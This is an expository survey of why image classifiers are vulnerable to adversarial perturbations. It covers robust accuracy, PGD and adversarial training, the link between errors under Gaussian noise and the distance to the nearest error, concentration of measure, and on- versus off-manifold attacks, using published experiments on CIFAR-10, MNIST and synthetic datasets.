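# Fit to the training distribution and vulnerability to adversarial perturbations

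## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err, and the changed input is an adversarial example. A classifier here is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, illustrate the effect with a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly. Adding a faint layer of noise changes the label to "wombat", although the two pictures look the same to a human. Szegedy and colleagues documented the effect in deep networks in 2013, and researchers have disagreed about its cause since.

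A network may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because it has learned its data badly. It may have had too few images to learn from, or heavy cropping and recolouring may have distorted the training images so much that they no longer resembled the images it is used on. If so, a network with a better fit would be harder to fool. Whether this explanation holds depends a good deal on what "badly" means.

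Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example as a perturbed image that meets three conditions. It lies within a set distance of the original image. It has the same label as the original under a ground-truth rule, which stands for how a human would label the images. Finally, the classifier labels the original correctly and the perturbed image incorrectly. The second condition excludes the trivial case of redrawing a 3 until it is a 7. The permitted distance, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A common choice for images is the maximum norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 in that norm lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

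### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. A network with low standard accuracy therefore has low robust accuracy even if the attack overturns few of its correct answers. In an invented example, an attack lowers network A's accuracy from 95% to 45% and network B's from 60% to 40%. B ends with the lower robust accuracy, but the attack overturns about half of A's correct answers and only a third of B's. Anyone who claims that a badly fitted network is "more exposed" has to say whether they mean that it has lower robust accuracy or that it loses a larger share of its correct answers.

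In principle, robust accuracy is measured against the worst perturbation within the budget. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes finding that perturbation exactly as intractable in general, so evaluators search for a good approximation, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near the original image and computes how the network's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has exceeded the budget, and repeats. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the whole budget in a single step.

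Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a stronger standard set called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third uses gradients differently, and the fourth only queries the network's outputs. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench lists 98 robust models at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

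### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training fits a network to ordinary examples, without attacks. It looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small over the training distribution D, the probability distribution from which the original, unaugmented training examples come. Adversarial training instead fits the network to examples perturbed during training to raise its loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one nested problem:

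$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

For an image x with label y, the inner maximization finds the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. Without the inner maximization, the formula describes standard training. In practice, PGD performs the inner step, which can make training require up to fifty times as much computation, according to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

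Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unmodified images and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training can also go on too long, because robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

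### Why a weak attack misleads

An attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true figure, and the bound may be loose. The CIFAR-10 network just mentioned scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against FGSM alone, at large budgets. These networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

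PGD can also fail, and Croce and Hein isolated one way this happens. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the right label, that gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients vanished at almost every coordinate, divided its scores by a constant, and got a much more accurate assessment from the same attack. So a training method that only makes a network more confident can appear to make it more robust.

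Such cases were once the norm. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong symptom of this problem is that attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed where attacks with full access fail. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%.

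### How tiny changes add up

Changes of this size can alter a classifier's output because many small effects add up. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the products, and picks one of two labels according to the sign of the total. Take a colour image 32 pixels on a side, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the image score +0.5, which gives it the right label. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount (ignoring values already at their limits). Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The score drops to −0.46 and the label flips.

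The smallest budget that works is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.5/30.72, which is a little above 4/255. With the same weights but only 100 values, the full 8/255 would have moved the total by 0.03. Random signs would also have failed, because most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the argument its general form. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, a budget of ε can shift the total by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. The paper tested this on a linear classifier (logistic regression) that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier fitted its data well by ordinary standards, with an error rate of 1.6% on unmodified digits, but the rate rose to 99% at a budget of 0.25. That budget is large on a scale from 0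 to 1, though people can still read the digits.

The sum above is exact for linear models, but how far the argument carries over to deep networks is disputed. The argument assumes that the network behaves linearly near an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the direction of an FGSM attack than along a random one. The sum is at best part of the explanation for deep networks.

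### Four meanings of poor fit

The phrase "the distribution a network has learned" can mislead when the network is a classifier. The probability of meeting an image x with a label y is the product of p(x), how often the image occurs, and p(y|x), how probable the label is given the image. Training penalises a classifier only for wrong labels, which concerns p(y|x). The density p(x) determines how much each image counts in the average loss. The trained network does not provide an estimate of how likely an image is, and a classifier of cats and dogs will return "cat" or "dog" even for a picture of static.

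Two collections in which the same images occur with very different frequencies can thus share one Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error for a known distribution, if the labels depend on the images in the same way. Where p(x) is zero, the training loss does not constrain the label, but the network still assigns one because a classifier divides the entire space of possible inputs into labelled regions. A classifier therefore learns a decision rule, and "poor fit" can refer to at least four different things.

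The simplest form of poor fit is high test error, meaning frequent mistakes on new samples from the training distribution. It can result from too few training examples, wrong labels, or a network too small for the task.

Off-distribution error is wrong behaviour on inputs that the training distribution rarely or never produces, and a network with very low test error can still make many such errors. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional set, called the data manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. An adversarial perturbation may stay on the manifold or leave it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of noise. It assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They trained a network to make no such errors on noise, but moving a noise image by a single gradient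 step produced them again.

Practitioners seldom train on images exactly as collected. They crop, recolour, flip or mix them, and the network then fits the distribution of the altered images, called the augmented distribution. An augmentation gap can arise because a network that fits this distribution perfectly may still face rather different images at test time. Augmentation strength is how far the procedure alters each image, and augmentation probability is how often it does so. The distribution gap is a measured distance between the distribution trained on and the one tested on. Ordinary augmentation, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe it, uses changes such as small shifts that one expects to find in the test set anyway, so it need not open much of a gap. Severe recolouring can open a larger one, and the discussion of contrastive adversarial training covers its measured effect on robust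 accuracy.

Density error applies to generative models, which learn the distribution of the images and can sample new ones or score given ones. "Learned the distribution badly" is literally true only of these models, when they give some images too much probability and others too little. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a classifier built on a generative model, a type of Boltzmann machine, on handwritten digits. Its error was 0.88% on unmodified images and 97.5% on adversarial images with a budget of 0.25, so using a generative model is not enough to make a classifier resist attack. But a low classification error does not establish that the model learned the density accurately, and Goodfellow and colleagues allowed that some other form of generative training might help.

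### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that classifiers that fit the training distribution worse are more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The idea is old, and Goodfellow and colleagues recount that early explanations of adversarial examples included overfitting and insufficient regularisation, along with the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A limiting case also supports the hypothesis. Petersen and Zech show that a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if every possible image either can occur under the distribution or is meaningless to a human, because the classifier then agrees with the human rule on every image that means something to a human.

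This guarantee does not apply to photographs, because they do not fill the space of pixel arrays. Petersen and Zech give a two-dimensional example. All the data lie on a horizontal line, with one class to the left of the origin and the other to the right, and the true boundary is vertical. A classifier whose boundary is tilted until it almost follows the line still separates the two classes without error. But if the boundary's normal direction is (0.1, 0.995), a data point at distance 1 from the true boundary is only 0.1 from the classifier's, and a short step off the line changes the label the classifier assigns. This classifier has no test error but a great deal of off-distribution error, so the hypothesis fails for it if fit is measured by test error and holds if fit is measured by off-distribution error.

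On a rival view, a good fit can itself cause vulnerability. If images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can erase, a network that uses them becomes both more accurate and easier to attack.

Another possibility is that fit and vulnerability are independent. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the inherent geometry of the models, and treats overfitting and poor generalisation as insufficient explanations. The shape of the data may also matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) surveys theorems showing that every classifier has adversarial examples on some artificial image distributions, but that they are avoidable on others, where each class occupies a sufficiently small region. Networks trained on different subsets of the data also often misclassify the same adversarial example.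 Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this agreement is hard to explain if each network merely overfitted its own sample.

Conversely, a network can fit very badly without being vulnerable. A classifier that gives every image the same label is right about a tenth of the time on ten equally common classes, and no perturbation can change its answer. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD converged to predicting a single fixed class, although standard training could make the same networks accurate.

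## Errors under random noise and the distance to the nearest error

An image classifier will sometimes mislabel a photograph with enough random noise added, even when a person can still recognise what it shows. Such mistakes seem less strange than adversarial examples, because the noise is visible and nobody chose it to do harm. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that the two kinds of mistake have the same source. They argued that networks' error rate under random noise already implies that errors lie very close to the original image. Such noisy images hardly ever occur in the training distribution, so mistakes on them are off-distribution errors. The argument therefore supports the hypothesis that poor fit causes vulnerability, provided fit includes behaviour on noisy images.

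The noise here is Gaussian, meaning that each colour value receives an independent random shift from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The error set E contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. The error rate under noise, μ, is the share of noisy copies of an image that fall in E. An attacker looks for the point of E nearest to the unmodified image. Ford and colleagues measure the distance to that point in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7.

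### The half-space formula

Suppose that the classifier is linear, so that its decision boundary is a flat plane at distance d from a correctly classified image. If noise never changes the right label, every point beyond the plane is an error, and E is a half-space. The noise pushes the image in thousands of directions at once, but only the part perpendicular to the plane can carry it across. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. An error occurs when it exceeds d. With Z for a standard normal variable and Φ(t) for the probability that Z is at most t,

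$$\mu = P(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The inverse function Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half, so the distance comes out positive.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. For a CIFAR-10 image with n values, a typical noise vector has length σ√n, or about 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. If the attacker could spread a change of 0.23 evenly over the image, each value would move by about one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

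If the input had only three values, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the plane, so the nearby error would not be surprising. Adding dimensions makes the random vectors longer but doesn't change the distance to the plane. Most of a long random vector runs parallel to the plane and has no effect on the label.

The distance also grows very slowly as errors become rarer. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.48 away when the error rate is one in a million, and 0.60 away when it is one in a billion. Ford and colleagues calculate that even under very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away.

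### How closely networks follow it

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so the formula might not hold for networks. Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet photograph collection. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They plotted the medians for groups of 50 images. Most points lay close to the line the formula gives for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicts.

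Individual images deviate from the formula more than medians do. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at about 0.25. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.19, but an attack allowed to produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024. The distances found by attack are upper estimates, because PGD may miss a closer error.

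This is good evidence that the boundary near a typical image is roughly flat at the scale of these perturbations. It is weaker evidence that noise errors explain adversarial examples, because when the boundary is flat, both follow from the distance d, and one could equally use the formula to derive the noise errors from d. The formula does rule out the idea that adversarial examples require an unusual region of errors that random sampling would never reach. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through image space and found errors from noise and errors from PGD in the same connected region.

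### What training on noise changed

If the two kinds of error are linked, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues trained networks on images with added Gaussian noise, drawing a new noise scale for each image up to a fixed maximum. On ImageNet, training with a maximum of 0.4 raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five severities, and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 75.9% to 74.2%. The distance to the nearest error also increased. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also reduced errors under noise and increased the distance to the nearest error, but it had a smaller effect on errors under noise than noise training did, and a larger effect on the distance.

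The CIFAR-10 results distinguish accuracy on clean images from behaviour under noise. The table gives accuracy under two types of noise from a standard image-corruption benchmark, averaged over five severities.

| CIFAR-10 network | Speckle noise | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.8% | 59.3% |
| Adversarial training | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Training on Gaussian noise, up to σ = 0.1 | 91.1% | 91.8% |
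| Training on Gaussian noise, up to σ = 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images, but the resulting network makes far fewer mistakes under noise than the standard one and is much harder to attack. Ranking these two networks by error under noise therefore gives the correct order of robustness to attack, unlike ranking them by clean test error. But error under noise gives the wrong order for networks trained on noise. Both of them do better under noise than the adversarially trained network, but Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training gave more protection against PGD. Noise training also lowered accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images, which the discussion of augmentation in standard training explains in terms of image frequencies.

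Noise training leaves many errors. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At that error rate, the half-space formula still predicts adversarial examples nearby.

The link between errors under random noise and the distance to the nearest error does not always hold. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, resists small changes to each pixel, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, in which the network learned to round each pixel towards black or white. This removes small changes and makes the network's response far from linear.

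Random noise can also expose false defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they deprived the attacker of useful gradients. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, a test that doesn't use gradients.

### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

Ford and colleagues add a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary. Among all shapes of equal area in the plane, a circle has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is the counterpart for normally distributed points: among all sets that a random point hits with probability μ, a half-space grows the least when one adds every point within a distance ε of it. For noise of scale σ around an image, any error set E with probability μ satisfies

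$$P\big(\text{distance from } x \text{ to } E \le \varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where x is a random noisy copy. The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Half of all noisy copies therefore lie within that distance of an error, whatever the classifier. This is the expression from the half-space formula again, now as an upper limit on the median distance for every possible error set.

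The theorem bounds the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean image. For example, a hypothetical classifier might label everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image correctly and everything further away wrongly. At σ = 0.1, the lengths of the noise vectors cluster tightly around 5.54, so about 1% of noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. No real network is likely to have such a boundary. Still, the example shows that inferring ordinary adversarial examples from noise errors requires the measured flatness of real boundaries as well as the theorem.

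Ford and colleagues used PGD on 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to estimate the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. All five of their networks came close to the theoretical limit. Adversarial training had increased the median distance mainly by making errors under noise rarer, as the inequality requires for any network already near the limit.

### Two concentric spheres

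The same geometry can apply to the training distribution itself. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset in which every quantity is known. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point came from. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

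They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. The attacked point stays on its own sphere, so it keeps its true label and remains within the data distribution. The attack still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although that does not prove there were none.

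These are test errors in the ordinary sense, only too rare for random sampling to find. Gilmer and colleagues proved that even rare errors must be close to most points. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The proof uses the fact that, for a given error rate, the error set furthest on average from the rest of the sphere is a cap, the piece that a plane cuts off. In high dimensions, any single coordinate of a random point is close to a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√n, so almost all points lie near the equator, and a cap containing 1% of the sphere must extend almost to the equator. For n = 500, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. Gilmer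 and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with sample sizes ranging from 1,000 to unlimited. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum.

On this dataset the hypothesis holds in its simplest form, since the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to reduce its test error. A network designed for the task can still have a flawed boundary when its test error is tiny. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes, and it is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With one million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its coefficients were outside that range (the paper gives both 325 and 394). The wrong coefficients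 average out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point along the axes where they are wrong.

Average loss did not reflect this defect. When Gilmer and colleagues started the same network with a perfect boundary and kept training it, the average test loss fell further, but the worst-case loss rose and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

Such errors are avoidable on the spheres. The 2018 paper *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method that uses a modest sample to build a classifier for the spheres that is near-perfect even under attack. The method uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart.

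### Data from a smooth generator

A bound from Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, does not require the classifier to make any errors at all. They assume that a generative model g produces the images from a latent vector z, a list of d independent standard normal numbers. They also assume that g is smooth: moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no class takes up more than half of the images, then the distance r from a random image to the nearest image with a different label satisfies

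$$P(r\le\eta)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality to the latent vectors. For an image of a given class, the latent vectors of all the other classes together have probability at least one half. Nearly every other latent vector lies within a short distance of a set that large, and the smooth generator turns a short step in z into a small change in the image. For η = 2L, the bound gives a probability of about 0.83. If images are scaled to have the same average length as their latent vectors, that length is at least √(d−1). With d = 100 and L = 1, the average length is about 10, and a change of length 2 would alter most labels.

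This bound applies to every classifier that divides the images into such classes, including a perfect one, so better training cannot overcome it. But a perfect classifier's label changes only where the true label changes, and then the altered image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Fawzi and colleagues argue that small changes would fool humans too if natural images came from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent vector. So if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

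The existing networks they measured were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. They trained a generator with 100 latent numbers on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. With that estimate, the bound implies that a quarter of the images have a label-changing perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's length. For a standard network, 0.02% was enough for a quarter of the images, and for an adversarially trained one, 0.2%. The adversarially trained network was more robust even though its error rate was 16.0%, against 3.9% for the standard one.

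### Do real images concentrate?

The spheres and the smooth generator both have a property called concentration of measure, meaning that any set of moderate probability lies close to almost every point. According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, several papers have used this property to prove that adversarial examples are inevitable for other distributions. Most of the evidence suggests that photographs lack this property.

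Gilmer and colleagues gave an early counterexample themselves. They constructed a half-space that contains 1% of MNIST digits and is 6.59 away from the average digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The construction works because digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so a set at the far end of a high-variance direction is far from most of the data. No such placement exists on a sphere, where all directions are alike.

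Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general test in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a set that contains at least a given share of the images but grows as little as possible when expanded to include everything within the perturbation budget. An imperfect classifier could, in principle, make all its errors in that set. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they chose a share to match the clean error of the network of Mądry and colleagues, and found a set that grew from 14.2% of test images to 29.2%. Attacks on that network succeeded on about 53%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where the set grew to 8.3% and attacks succeeded on 10.7%.

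In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among half-spaces instead and found sets that grow far less. On artificial Gaussian data, where the theoretical answer is 84.13%, their method returned 84.18%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it found a set that grew only from 5.2% of images to 6.3%. Concentration alone would therefore allow a classifier with about 5% clean error and robust accuracy near 94%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on the image collections they tested, but they do not show that any training method could find such a classifier.

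These measurements weaken the inference from the spheres to photographs, but most of the argument from noise still holds. Gaussian noise around an image concentrates whatever the distribution of the images, so a network that errs under noise must have errors close to most of the noisy copies. The predicted distance from the clean image to the nearest error depends on the shape of the network's boundary, and the thresholding network on MNIST shows that training can change that shape without reducing errors under noise.

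## Adversarial examples on and off the data manifold

Gilmer and colleagues rescaled each attacked point on the concentric spheres so that it stayed on its own sphere. Attacks on photographs normally have no such constraint and may produce pixel arrays that no camera would record. The network's mistake on such an image is an off-distribution error, which a better fit to real photographs would not necessarily remove. An attack that stays on the data manifold produces only images that could have appeared in the test set, so each misclassification it causes is a test error.

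Distinguishing on-manifold from off-manifold adversarial examples requires knowing where the manifold lies, and nobody knows this for photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) therefore used synthetic images with a known manifold and approximated the manifold of several real datasets.

### How to attack along the manifold

Their artificial dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and draws it as a 28×28-pixel image. The letter, the typeface and six transformation parameters completely determine the image and form its latent code. The decoder, the function that turns a code into an image, is differentiable, so one can calculate how every pixel responds to a small change in a transformation parameter.

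For real images, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class as an approximate decoder. They used handwritten digits (EMNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces labelled male or female (CelebA). The four collections contain between 60,000 and 960,000 training images, but each classifier was trained on only part of them. The main experiments used training sets of 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks trained at each size, so test error varied while the architecture stayed fixed.

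The ordinary attack was PGD on the pixels, with a budget of 0.3 in the maximum norm on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack changes the latent code z instead. It looks for the change ζ that most increases the loss of the classifier f on the decoded image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big), \qquad \eta = 0.3.$$

On FONTS, the result is the same letter, slightly turned or stretched. Moving along the manifold can change what an image shows, for example by turning a 5 into a 6, and a changed prediction would then be correct. The original label of an on-manifold adversarial example must therefore remain the most probable one under the true distribution. Using one decoder per class approximately ensures this, since a decoder for 5s generates only 5s. When Stutz and colleagues used a single decoder for all classes, some attacks changed the true class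 of the image even with a latent budget of 0.1.

They measured robustness by the attack's success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack overturns.

### Ordinary perturbations leave the manifold

Some background pixels in EMNIST digits are always black, so a perturbation that lightens one of them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues also measured how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold. On FONTS, they held the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the transformation parameters whose image came closest to the attacked one. The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. They got the same result on EMNIST when they approximated the manifold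 around each digit by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

Their explanation starts from a network that fits its data well. Suppose that the expected loss g is constant on the manifold near an image x, as it roughly is when the loss is close to zero on all such images. A small step along the manifold, in a tangent direction v, then leaves the loss unchanged, so

$$\nabla g(x)\cdot v = 0 \quad\text{for every tangent direction } v.$$

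If a model fits the data well, the gradient of its loss must be perpendicular to the data manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient moves the input off the manifold. The training images don't determine the size of the gradient, so the loss could rise steeply or gently in that direction.

The measured distances are weaker evidence than they may seem, because almost any perturbation would move an image off the manifold. The FONTS manifold around a given letter has six dimensions and the space of images has 784, so on average only 6/784 of a random perturbation's squared length, less than 1%, lies along the manifold. The distances still show that successful attacks need not follow the directions in which the data vary.

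### Robustness on the manifold follows test error

On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed in all four datasets. The changes were recognisable, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover. With more training images, test error and the on-manifold attack's success rate fell together. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, and less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder's images were less realistic.

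Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images from the training distribution. This is partly true by definition, since every successful attack produces a test error. But test error is an average over the distribution, while the attack searches for the worst case near each image. On the 500-dimensional spheres, a network with no errors in 20 million test points still had errors close to most points. Test error and the attack's success rate fell together on letters and digits, but this is an empirical result and need not hold at much lower error rates.

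They also trained on on-manifold adversarial examples to improve the fit. This lowered test error on FONTS, most of all when training images were scarce. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST as the approximation of the manifold got worse. On Fashion-MNIST, they recovered the gain by training on the most damaging shifts, rotations and other simple transformations of each image. Applying such transformations at random helped less.

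### Ordinary robustness stays the same

The success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed as test error fell. In fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% at every training-set size. It varied clearly with test error only in adversarially trained networks.

The relationship was also flat for attacks in the Euclidean norm. These attacks succeeded less often, which matters because success rates near 100% could hide differences between networks. On CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also compared the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion. Results were similar on FONTS and EMNIST for perturbations transferred from another network, although these succeeded far less often.

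This result concerns the share of correct answers lost. Robust accuracy can still rise a little as test error falls, because the network starts with more correct answers.

Earlier work had reported that more accurate networks are less robust. Stutz and colleagues point out that one such comparison, on ImageNet, used networks with different architectures and training methods, which also affect robustness. For a fixed architecture and standard training, they found that better generalisation from more data neither helped nor harmed robustness. They accept that adversarial training makes learning harder, because the network must learn to ignore seemingly random patterns off the manifold as well as perform the task. On FONTS, adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of standard training.

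### A task with almost unlimited data

A training set of 40,000 images is small, so adversarial examples might still disappear if a network had nearly all the data it could use. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tests this with Squiggles, a dataset of computer-drawn curves. The classifier has to decide whether a curve crosses itself. People can do this too, so they can judge whether a mistake is understandable.

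The main version of the dataset generates each curve from 1,200 latent numbers, which are the amplitudes, frequencies and phases of a sum of sine waves. It computes 100 points along the curve, draws them as a 60-by-60-pixel image, and labels the image by checking geometrically whether the line through the points crosses itself. An attack on the latent numbers can therefore recompute the true label after every change. Stutz and colleagues had to rely on class-specific decoders to know the true label, and their manifolds did not include the boundary between classes.

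Kindermans and Staats trained a standard 34-layer network on about 66 million curves without repeating any. It correctly classified 98.75% of new curves and 98.72% of curves drawn by a different formula. The same architecture reached 97.95% with about 2 million training images and 89.35% with about 33,000, so the task is not trivial.

They measured how hard an image is by estimating the distance from its latent code to the true boundary, which is the smallest change that makes a crossing appear or disappear. They guided this search with a second network, trained on the other kind of curve, so that the first network's errors would not distort it. Only 6% of ordinary test images lay within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of misclassified ones, so most test errors occurred on curves that nearly or barely cross.

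Adversarial errors from pixel attacks did not follow this pattern. A barely visible change, with a Euclidean length of 0.15, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The images it affected included easy and difficult curves in about the same proportions as the test set. The table shows how much less an attack reduced accuracy when it had to stay on the manifold.

| Image size | Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
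| 60 × 60 | Standard | None | 98.75% |
| 60 × 60 | Standard | Along the manifold | 94.8% |
| 60 × 60 | Standard | Pixels, length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| 60 × 60 | With Gaussian noise | Pixels, length 0.15 | 92.84% |
| 120 × 120 | Standard | None | 99.59% |
| 120 × 120 | Standard | Along the manifold | 98.62% |
| 120 × 120 | With Gaussian noise | Pixels, length 0.15 | 96.50% |
| 120 × 120 | With Gaussian noise | Pixels, length 0.30 | 88.52% |

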